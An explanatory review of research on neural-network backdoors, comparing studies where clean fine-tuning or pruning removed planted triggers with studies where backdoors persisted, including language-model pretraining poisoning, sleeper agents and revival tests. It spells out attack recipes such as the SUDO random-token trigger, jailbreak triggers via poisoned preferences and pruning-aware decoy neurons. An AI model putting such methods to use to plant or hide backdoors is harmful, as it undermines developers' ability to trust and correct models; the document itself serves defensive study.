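# Why some studies find neural-network backdoors easy to remove and others find that they persist

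## Backdoors, triggers and how removal is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour planted in a neural network that stays hidden until the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In several experiments on image classifiers, researchers removed backdoors by briefly training the models further on clean data, sometimes after pruning part of the network. Backdoors in language models have survived long training in several experiments, including training meant to make the models safe. The best known of these experiments is the 2024 "sleeper agents" study.

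Both findings can be right, because the experimenters planted different backdoors, trained the models differently afterwards, and did not always mean the same thing by "removed".

### A sticker on a stop sign and a string in a prompt

In the classic image example, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto some of the stop signs in a set of US road-sign photographs and relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. A network trained on the mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The yellow square is the trigger. Classifying the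 stop sign as a speed-limit sign is the target behaviour, which is whatever the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present.

For a chatbot, the trigger can be a string of characters and the target behaviour can be gibberish. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted documents written as conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the reply is a run of random characters. They suggest that a publisher could put the string on its web pages so that a model which retrieves them produces nothing useful. Anthropic has described a later version of the attack that takes less work. The attacker copies up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then adds the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. A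 model trained on enough of these documents continues normal text fluently but produces nonsense after the trigger.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "poisoning" for any attack at the training stage. It separates attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from backdoor attacks, which affect only a small set of inputs. A developer who monitors the usual performance figures will normally notice the first kind, but a backdoor is harder to catch because it leaves those figures roughly unchanged.

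### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can poison some of someone else's training data, or train a model and hand it over with the backdoor already in it. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call these partial and full control in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*.

When an attacker has only partial control, the main quantity is the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has written or altered. This rate can be very small. One face-recognition attack in the survey by Guo and colleagues used black-framed glasses as the trigger and worked more than 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of about 0.01%. But the attacker does not choose how the model trains, and may not choose the labels either.

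A supplier with full control has far more options. They can choose the learning rate (which scales how much each training step changes the weights), run as many steps as they like, rewrite the training objective, or edit the weights directly. They can also test the backdoor before release. The customer's acceptance test limits them. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who rejects any model whose accuracy on held-out data falls below a set target. The supplier also doesn't have to deliver a whole model. Many developers download adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise an existing model, and Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted backdoors in adapters that changed less than 1% of a model's parameters.

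The stage at which an attacker inserts a backdoor into a language model also determines how much training follows. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. Anyone who can publish online can try to get text into this training data. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to appear in the periodic copies that developers download.

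The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it on example requests paired with the desired answers. Developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) caution in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, however, that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of web poisoning.

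Many developers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. They may also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own outputs and training favours those that earn a high reward. An attacker can corrupt the preferences or scores if people supply them. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites such attacks that planted a universal jailbreak trigger, a string that makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

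Clean training is any training after the attacker's last poisoned example, whether or not anyone intends it as a defence. Poison in the pretraining data is followed by any clean text left in pretraining, then by SFT, DPO and RL. Poison in the SFT data is followed only by DPO and RL. If a backdoor enters during RL, the model may undergo no clean training afterwards unless a customer fine-tunes it.

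The recipient of a supplied model can pick up this training sequence at any stage. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, and added more pretraining, a short round of SFT and a large amount of RL. If Kimi K2.5 had contained a backdoor, all of this would have been clean training by people who didn't know the backdoor was there.

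### Attack success rate and what to read beside it

Nearly every experiment on backdoors reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Zhan and colleagues write it as an expectation:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x\oplus\delta)=a^{*}]\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ an ordinary input, $\delta$ the trigger, $x\oplus\delta$ the same input with the trigger inserted, and $a^{*}$ the target behaviour. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the model does what the attacker wants and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over inputs. In practice, the experimenter inserts the trigger into some test inputs and counts how many produce the target behaviour. The number of test inputs can be small. Zhan and colleagues use 100 triggered inputs per setting, so one input moves the ASR by a percentage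 point, and a result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of around 3%.

The rate of false triggering is the same average without the trigger:

$$\mathrm{FTR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)=a^{*}]\big]$$

Clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs. An attacker wants a high ASR, a false triggering rate near zero, and the same clean accuracy as a model without a backdoor. Souly and colleagues test precision more strictly by inserting strings that resemble the trigger without matching it and recording how often the model behaves normally.

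A low ASR means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it. Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, with equal numbers of each in the test set. An attacker has trained it to classify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, and two defenders try to remove the backdoor. In these invented figures, false triggering is the share of stop signs without a sticker that the network classifies as speed-limit signs.

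| Network | ASR | False triggering | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95% | 1% | 90% |
| After the first repair | 2% | 1% | 88% |
| After the second repair | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The second repair has the lower ASR because the network now labels every picture "warning sign". It never labels a stop sign "speed limit", but it is right only a third of the time, by chance. A network that labelled every picture "speed limit" would have an ASR of 100% without having a backdoor, and only its false triggering rate, also 100%, would reveal this. Guo and colleagues therefore ask for "harmless removal", which brings the ASR close to zero while keeping accuracy about the same.

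Something close to the second repair has happened with a real language model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to follow planted hints towards wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. They then tried to undo this with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely. The rate at which a hint turned a right answer into the planted wrong one fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, but accuracy on questions with a hint was only 0.7%, so the model had stopped giving the correct answer as well as the planted one. Accuracy on questions without a hint was still 39.5%, down from 46.8%, and a tester who checked only those would have missed most of the damage. Clean accuracy needs to be measured alongside the ASR, and where the task has a right answer, it makes sense to check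 accuracy on triggered inputs too.

The same experiment shows why an ASR needs a baseline from a model that nobody has tampered with. Hints misled Qwen3-4B 19.8% of the time before any bad training, so a rate of 15% after a repair would be better than the original model's. Other target behaviours almost never occur by accident. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models that went through the same training pipeline without poison had an ASR of 0.0% at every stage and size, so any clear activation in the poisoned models pointed to the backdoor.

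### Removed, suppressed, persistent

A backdoor is persistent if the trigger still produces the target behaviour after a stated amount of clean training. To test this, researchers train the model on clean data, insert the trigger, and compare the ASR with that of an unpoisoned model. They also have to decide how large a difference counts as persistence. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO relative to unpoisoned models. By that standard, a backdoor whose ASR falls from 100% to 10% has persisted, while someone interested in defences could report the same result as a 90% reduction. Some of the disagreement between studies is only about what counts as persistence.

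A claim about backdoor removal has to include the amount of training because the ranking of two backdoors can change during training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, one backdoor's attack success rate dropped faster than another's but was higher after 3,000 steps.

If the attack success rate (ASR) is low after training, the backdoor may have been removed or only suppressed. A suppressed backdoor comes back with little effort, while a removed one stays gone even under tests designed to revive it. ASR is near zero in both cases, so a single measurement isn't enough to distinguish them.

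The usual way to test whether a removed backdoor can be revived is to retrain the repaired network on a small amount of poisoned data. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrain a repaired image classifier for five passes over 1,000 pictures, only a few of which carry the trigger and the attacker's label. They retrain a network that never had a backdoor in the same way. If the repaired network picks up the behaviour quickly and the clean one does not, part of the backdoor remained after the repair. They also test a network repaired by training on triggered pictures with their correct labels, to show how a thorough removal behaves under the test. This repair requires full knowledge of the trigger, so it is useful for comparison but of little use as a defence.

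The dose of poisoned training has to be small, as Fu and Gao found with their adapters. They edited the weights of a poisoned adapter until its ASR was 0%, then trained the model on five poisoned examples. After one pass the ASR was back at 100%, while the untouched base model, given the same five examples, was still at 0%. After a second pass the base model also reached 100%, so the test could no longer distinguish a backdoor that had survived the repair from one learned from scratch. The choice of control matters too. A model with an adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples reached only 41.7% after the second pass, so the repair would have looked worse compared with that model than with the base model. One way to address the dose problem is to test a range of doses. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses 10 to 500 poisoned examples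 and produces a curve for each defence.

Revival does not always need an attacker. He and colleagues also continued training their repaired models on 6,000 reasoning problems unrelated to the planted hints. In GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model that they had repaired with SFT, the rate at which hints misled the model rose from 5.9% to 11.1%. This is weak evidence of a returning backdoor, since the original model's rate was 26.1% before anyone trained it to cheat. But it shows that a measurement taken right after repair can stop being accurate after ordinary further training.

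Another approach is to look inside the network. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) introduces a score for how closely the backdoor-related neurons of a repaired network resemble those of the backdoored one. The score stayed high after various defences had lowered the ASR.

Whether a backdoor counts as removed therefore always depends on which tests researchers have tried, and much of the literature relies on weak tests. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and had almost never tested defences against an attacker who knew about them and planned around them.

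All of these tests assume that the tester knows the trigger. Experimenters know it because they chose it, but a defender normally doesn't and has little chance of finding it by trial. In a worked example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model correctly answers questions such as what the capital of Peru is, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its accuracy without the phrase is about 0.88, the same as before the poisoning, so a tester would have to guess those two words to see anything wrong. Because the defender can measure clean accuracy but not the ASR, they have to decide how much clean training is enough without the measure that every experiment uses to judge this.

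## Retraining and pruning small networks, 2017–2018

The first attempts to remove backdoors had mixed results. In 2017 one group almost eliminated a backdoor from a handwritten-digit classifier by briefly retraining the classifier on clean data. Another group found that a backdoor in a traffic-sign network still caused errors after the network was retrained for a different country's signs. In 2018 researchers tried ordinary fine-tuning on three backdoored networks. The attack success rate fell to zero for a face-recognition backdoor but stayed above 90% for a traffic-sign backdoor.

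### Handwritten digits and Swedish road signs

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, considered a company that buys a trained network and cannot see how the supplier trained it. Their networks had one hidden layer of 300 neurons and classified the handwritten digits in MNIST. The trigger was any image of the digit 4 printed in a computer font, rather than a mark added to an image. The researchers trained ten networks on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed 4s, with a different target label for the printed 4s in each network. On average, the networks assigned the target label to 99.2% of the printed 4s in the test set.

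The researchers then retrained the networks on handwritten digits only. After 12,000 examples, a fifth of the original training set, the average ASR was 5.9%, and accuracy on handwritten digits had fallen from about 98% to about 96%. A network that never had a backdoor lost about the same amount, so removing the backdoor doesn't explain the loss. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell because the smaller set of digits was less representative than the full one. Later work often left out the comparison with a clean network. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) audited six protocols for evaluating backdoor defences and found that none applied the same defence to a matching clean network.

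The choice of trigger probably made this an easy case. A printed 4 looks a lot like a handwritten 4, so retraining on correctly labelled 4s also affects how the network treats the trigger. Clean photographs of stop signs, by contrast, contain nothing that resembles a yellow sticker. One of the ten target labels was "4", the correct answer, so the network with that target had no harmful behaviour to remove.

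Gu and colleagues retrained the backdoored US traffic-sign network from *BadNets* on clean data for a new task. In their scenario, a user downloads the network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes rather than three. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. For comparison, the researchers adapted a US network trained without the backdoor in the same way.

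| Swedish network adapted from | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoored network's by 13.3. The backdoored network did better on ordinary pictures, so a user who checked only those would have preferred it.

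The *BadNets* abstract reports a larger drop, 25%, which matches a strengthened version of the attack. The researchers found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights feeding these neurons by 20 before handing over the US network. The Swedish network then classified only 45.1% of triggered signs correctly, though its accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

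The trigger still activated the same neurons in the Swedish network, as it had to, because the user had left every weight leading to them unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can survive a common way of reusing a model, but it is weak evidence about training that updates the whole network.

### Fine-tuning and pruning on three networks

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, compared several ways of repairing a network when the supplier has full control of its training. (Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had also worked on *BadNets*; this Liu is not the Liu of *Neural Trojans*.) They rebuilt three published attacks:

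- A face-recognition network identifies 1,283 people. The trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses, and the network identifies anyone wearing them as one person chosen by the attacker.
- A speech-recognition network classifies spoken digits. The trigger is a noise pattern, and the network reports the next digit up, so a spoken 3 becomes a 4. The researchers added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones.
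- A traffic-sign network has the Post-it trigger from *BadNets*, but with random wrong labels, so any misclassification counts as a success for the attacker.

Fine-tuning here means continuing to train the supplied network on clean data, with a smaller learning rate than in the original training. The researchers ran it until the network converged, which took a few minutes.

Pruning needs no training. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data has dropped by a set amount. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer and allowed a drop of about four points. This lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors stopped working only after the defender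 had deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level.

Fine-pruning combines the two methods by pruning first and then fine-tuning what is left. The table gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Speech | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
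| Traffic signs | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |

The traffic-sign row uses a different measure, because that attack has no single target label:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{A_{\text{trigger}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{trigger}}$ is the network's accuracy on signs with the trigger and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is its accuracy on signs without it. An ASR of 28.8% means the Post-it still lowers accuracy from 87.3% to about 62%. Even a perfect repair might not bring the ASR to zero. In the *BadNets* experiments, the trigger lowered the accuracy of a US network with no backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, an ASR of about 9%. The fine-pruned network's ASR is well above that, so much of the backdoor's effect remained.

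### Why fine-tuning can miss a backdoor

Liu and colleagues explain the failures of fine-tuning by the neurons that *BadNets* had identified, which are active when the trigger is present and silent otherwise. They found such neurons in the face and speech networks as well. All three networks use a common type of neuron whose output is

$$a=\max(0,\;w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the input from the previous layer, $w$ the weights on that input and $b$ a constant called the bias. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the error $L$ would change if the weight changed slightly. For the incoming weights, the gradient is

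$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,w\cdot h+b>0\,]\cdot h$$

If a clean input leaves $w\cdot h+b$ below zero, the middle term is 0, and so is the gradient. The gradient for the neuron's outgoing weights is also 0, because it is proportional to $a$, which is 0. If every clean input does this, fine-tuning on clean data leaves the neuron as the attacker made it, and the trigger can still activate it.

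Pruning removes the backdoor because it deletes the neurons least active on clean inputs, which include the backdoor neurons. The fine-tuning that follows mainly restores the accuracy lost in pruning.

The results only partly fit this account. Backdoor neurons stood out clearly in the face network, yet fine-tuning alone brought its ASR to zero. Fine-tuning may have disabled the backdoor without changing a silent neuron's own weights, by changing the earlier layers that feed it or the active neurons that offset its effect on the final label.

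Backdoor neurons also aren't always inactive on clean data. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues picked out the 1% of neurons in a network's second-to-last layer whose activity differed most between triggered and clean pictures. In a digit classifier, these neurons had an average activation of 4.74 with the trigger and 1.19 without it. Training on clean data can change neurons like these, even if it changes them less than others.

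### An attacker who expects pruning

A supplier who knows that the customer will prune the network can prepare for it. Liu and colleagues designed such an attack, which they call pruning-aware, in four steps:

1. The attacker trains the network on clean data.
2. The attacker deletes the neurons that are silent on clean inputs.
3. The attacker trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to use the same neurons as the ordinary task. If the network is too small to learn both, the attacker puts a neuron back and tries again.
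4. The attacker restores the deleted neurons, because the customer specified the size of the network, and lowers their biases to keep them silent.

The restored neurons act as decoys, so a customer who prunes the least active neurons removes them first and leaves the backdoor intact. In the face network, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped only after pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23%. In the speech network, lowering the ASR to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the ordinary attack.

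This attack also tests the silent-neuron explanation. The backdoor now sits in neurons that clean inputs activate, so fine-tuning alone should work better than it did against the ordinary attack. It did for traffic signs, where the ASR fell from 89.9% to 41.9%. For speech it worked worse, lowering the ASR only from 78.0% to 52.0%. For faces it lowered the ASR to 0% against both attacks. Fine-pruning lowered the ASR to 0% for faces and speech and to 36.6% for traffic signs.

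The researchers treat the choice of attack and defence as a game. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus the attack success rate, and the attacker tries to minimise it. They publish the matrix of utilities for speech recognition, and the traffic-sign values below are calculated here in the same way.

| Defence | Speech, ordinary attack | Speech, pruning-aware | Traffic signs, ordinary attack | Traffic signs, pruning-aware |
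|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.585 | 0.508 |

Fine-pruning is a better defence than fine-tuning in every column of the table, so the defender doesn't need to guess which attack is coming. The attacker's best choice, however, depends on the defence. Liu and colleagues write that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. This is true for traffic signs, but in the speech network the pruning-aware attack does slightly better against fine-tuning.

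The game covers only two attacks, and neither was designed to survive fine-pruning. Liu and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their defence would work against an attacker who prepares for it. Such an attacker would look for weights that contain the backdoor and are already near a minimum of the error on clean data, so that fine-tuning settles there without removing the backdoor. The researchers suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would destroy the backdoor, since fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch, but they leave open how much is needed.

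They also caution that all their networks were convolutional and used the same type of neuron, and that they could not be sure the defence would work on the recurrent networks then common in language processing. They measured ASR on the repaired networks without trying to revive the backdoors, so a 0% ASR could mean that a backdoor was either removed or suppressed.

Later work found that a backdoor can share neurons with the ordinary task without any special preparation. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. The attacker alters training examples but leaves their labels correct. Pruning that reduced accuracy by up to four points left the attack success rate unchanged in three dataset and network combinations, and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. The researchers did not fine-tune the networks after pruning,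 so the results are evidence against the assumption about silent neurons, but not against fine-pruning as a whole.

### Other tests of the same repairs

Wang and colleagues had much less success removing backdoors with clean training than the two Liu teams. They trained backdoored networks for one pass over clean pictures, in most cases a 10% sample of the original training data. The attack success rate (ASR) of a digit classifier fell only from 99.9% to 93.4%. The ASR of a face-recognition network fell from 97.2% to 95.1%, although the *Fine-Pruning* team had reached zero with a network of the same design, trained on the same collection of faces. The trigger was different, a small white square instead of sunglasses, and one pass over a small sample is probably much less training than training to convergence. The experiments don't show which difference mattered more.

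How the attacker planted the backdoor also mattered. Wang and colleagues tested two face-recognition networks in which an earlier team had planted backdoors by retuning particular neurons, without access to the original training data. Training on clean data cut the ASR from 99.9% to 10.9% in one network and from 97.6% to 0% in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that resetting a few key neurons is enough to disable this kind of backdoor, while poisoning the training data spreads a backdoor through all the layers. They also found that fine-pruning quickly damaged the accuracy of their traffic-sign classifier.

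By 2021, Guo and colleagues had judged in their survey that fine-tuning alone was generally unsatisfactory. But the same repair can give very different results against the same attack. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with *BadNets*-style backdoors at the same settings in two test set-ups, and counted a backdoor as cleared if the attack success rate was 5% or less. Fine-tuning cleared 11 of 11 networks in one set-up and 1 of 8 in the other. The set-ups differed in poisoning rate (10% and 5%) and in the version of the network, among other things. Xu and colleagues also found that the accuracy lost to fine-pruning depends on how much clean data the defender has. On networks without a working backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

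Researchers who wanted backdoors to last also found evidence that they persist. A model's owner can plant a backdoor as a watermark and later use it to prove that a copy was stolen. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) describes a watermark made of 100 abstract images, each with a randomly chosen label. The researchers trained networks to give these labels, then fine-tuned them on clean data for as many passes as the original training. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, still gave all 100 labels. The researchers also retrained two networks, originally trained on smaller collections, on a new set of pictures and put the original output layer back for the test. These networks still gave 72% and 62% of the labels, compared with 7% and 1% for networks that never had the watermark.

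Watermarks included in the training data from the start lasted at least as long as those added to a finished network, and sometimes much longer. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that plant a backdoor in a finished model and then remove it. According to *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025), further training on the original data can restore a faded watermark without showing the network the trigger images again, if fine-tuning hasn't moved the weights too far.

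In the 2018 watermark experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the networks at the learning rate used at the end of the original training, which was a hundredth of the starting rate. Such small steps may not have moved the weights far enough to disturb the watermark. In 2022, other researchers claimed that fine-tuning alone can remove backdoors if the learning rate is high.

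## Fine-tuning image classifiers at high learning rates, 2022

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that backdoors are easier to remove than earlier work had suggested. By fine-tuning with a high learning rate and plenty of clean data, they sharply reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of every attack they tried. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses a low learning rate, often failed in the same experiments. Later researchers who called fine-tuning ineffective mostly tested this ordinary version, and with far less clean data.

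### Three ways of using a backdoored model

The researchers tested six attacks on five datasets of small images, always at a poisoning rate of 10%. BadNets uses a patch in a fixed place. Blended lays a second image faintly over the whole image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and Input-aware generates a different trigger for each image. LF uses a trigger that is hard to spot in the image's frequencies. BadEncoder targets encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for classifiers to use.

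BadEncoder trains the encoder to give triggered pictures nearly the same output as one picture chosen by the attacker. The attack is designed for users who freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on top. When Sha and colleagues did this with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a new task from a different dataset, STL10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8%. When they trained the encoder along with the classifier, at an ordinary learning rate, the ASR fell to 12.7% after one epoch (one pass over the training data). Many users would train the encoder anyway because it improves accuracy, so removing the backdoor would take them no extra work. The Swedish traffic-sign backdoor in *BadNets* had survived in the easier case, where the early layers were left unchanged.

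The experiment that reused an STL10-trained encoder for CIFAR-10 is uninformative about backdoor removal, because the attack success rate (ASR) was only 0.2% even when the encoder was frozen, so there was almost nothing to remove.

A user may also take a trained classifier, replace its last layer and fine-tune the whole network for a new task. This removes the attacker's original label, so the researchers checked whether triggered pictures were still assigned to one class. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of these backdoors. For a BadNets network moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch, but then levelled off at around 20%.

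The hardest case was a classifier that the customer wants to use as it is. Here the researchers fine-tuned on a clean copy of the entire original training set, which gave the defender much more than the 5% of training data that Xu and colleagues describe as standard. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the Blended backdoor still had an ASR of 97.8%.

### Super-fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues then changed the learning rate. They had noticed that a high rate makes a network forget the trigger quickly, while a low rate preserves its accuracy. Their method, super-fine-tuning, alternates between the two:

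1. Start at a base rate of 0.0003, raise the rate steadily to a peak of 0.1 over a number of steps, and bring it back down to the base.
2. Repeat this cycle for about ten epochs.
3. Continue cycling for the remaining epochs, but with a lower peak of 0.001.

At the peak learning rate of 0.1, the same gradient moves the weights more than 300 times as far as at the base rate. The later cycles use lower learning rates to reduce overfitting.

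Super-fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the Blended backdoor from 99.8% to 8.1%, with a clean accuracy of about 94%. An ASR of 8.1% is effectively zero here because CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so a network with no backdoor gives any one label to about 10% of the test pictures. Sha and colleagues note that the result is in line with clean samples. The method also did better in the transfer setting, where it cut the BadNets ASR to 9.6% within three epochs.

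To isolate the effect of the learning rate, Sha and colleagues ran conventional fine-tuning at several fixed rates. At 0.0001, the attack success rate was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001, the backdoor gradually faded over the same period, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one epoch. Clean accuracy was lower at the higher rates, which is why the method repeatedly returns to a low one. The researchers give the original training rate as 0.001 in their settings but treat it as 0.0001 when they discuss this experiment, so it is unclear which rate left Blended at 97.8%.

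The amount of clean data mattered just as much. Super-fine-tuning still reduced the Blended ASR to 4.4% with 20% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set, but left it at 95.4% with 10%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made the method work again with 10% of the data. On CIFAR-100, this change lowered the Blended ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%. It also reduced accuracy, which fell from 91.9% to 88.1% for the Blended network on CIFAR-10.

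The failure at 10% may have come from fewer training steps rather than from the missing pictures themselves. A smaller data set means fewer steps per epoch, so if the first phase still lasted ten epochs, the network took only about a tenth as many steps at high learning rates. A longer first phase might then have worked as well as a higher peak.

A real defender would have trouble choosing the peak learning rate because they can't see the attack success rate. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* that defenders can tune their settings only to protect clean accuracy. A defender who did this with 10% of the CIFAR-10 data would prefer a peak of 0.1, which gives 91.9% accuracy instead of 88.1%, but the Blended trigger would still work 95% of the time on the network they deployed.

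### Studies that call fine-tuning ineffective

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a public toolkit for testing attacks and defences under common settings. Sha and colleagues had used an earlier version. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, and gave the defender 5% of the training data for fine-tuning. Most defences easily defeated the BadNets attack, but the Blended attack resisted most of them on all four data sets.

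They also found that fine-tuning is less effective against some lightly poisoned networks than against heavily poisoned ones. As they raised the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10%, the ASR left after fine-tuning typically rose at first and then fell sharply. Sha and colleagues tested only 10%, the rate in this range at which fine-tuning is most likely to work.

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern at learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03. Fine-tuning worked against BadNets and Blended when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the data and failed at 5% or less. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it lowered the Blended ASR only from 98.1% to 82.4%, and the BadNets ASR barely fell from 100%. The higher learning rates in this range helped slightly against Blended but reduced accuracy too much. All of these learning rates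 are well below super-fine-tuning's peak of 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether that method would also fail at low poisoning rates.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on 5% of the training data, again with a poisoning rate of 10%. The result depended heavily on the attack. The ASR fell to 1.5% for BadNets and 1.7% for Input-aware, but only to 78.4% for LF and 96.1% for Blended. Fine-pruning did worse than fine-tuning on BadNets, leaving an ASR of 57.1%.

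Wei and colleagues cite Sha and colleagues among the researchers who found ordinary fine-tuning insufficient. On that point the two groups agree, and their results for Blended on CIFAR-10 fit together well:

| Study | Clean data | Fine-tuning | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | 100% | Ordinary | 97.8% |
| Sha and colleagues | 100% | Super, peak 0.1 | 8.1% |
| Sha and colleagues | 20% | Super, peak 0.1 | 4.4% |
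| Sha and colleagues | 10% | Super, peak 0.1 | 95.4% |
| Wei and colleagues | 5% | Ordinary | 96.1% |

Differences in learning rate and the amount of clean data explain most of the apparent disagreement about this attack. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with the full training set, and when data were scarce, a high peak learning rate helped only when the researchers raised it further. The useful range of rates can be narrow. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tested a different defence, which includes a fine-tuning step, with 5% of the clean data. A rate of 0.001 failed against the Blended and LF attacks, 0.01 worked best, and 0.1 badly damaged accuracy.

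Of the two set-ups in which Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning against BadNets, it worked far better in the more heavily poisoned one. This fits the pattern that Wu and colleagues and Min and colleagues describe, though the set-ups also differed in other ways. Other factors matter for other attacks.

Dunnett and colleagues, however, compared 16 defences in 122,236 experiments and found that the poisoning rate made little difference to most of them. They used 2, 10 or 100 clean pictures per class, which was less clean data than the other groups used. The largest amount is 2% of CIFAR-10, a fifth of the smallest share that Sha and colleagues tried. With so few pictures, fine-tuning methods greatly reduced the models' accuracy on clean data.

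This survey's results also complicate the claim that fine-tuning is ineffective. It cites earlier researchers who had dismissed fine-tuning and proposed improvements, but only two of the newer fine-tuning methods clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning across all the survey's tests, and the rest were no more reliable. Fine-tuning can therefore be a poor defence and still be about as good as most of the alternatives. The survey and the evaluations by Wu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues did not test super-fine-tuning, so none of them directly contradicts the results reported for it.

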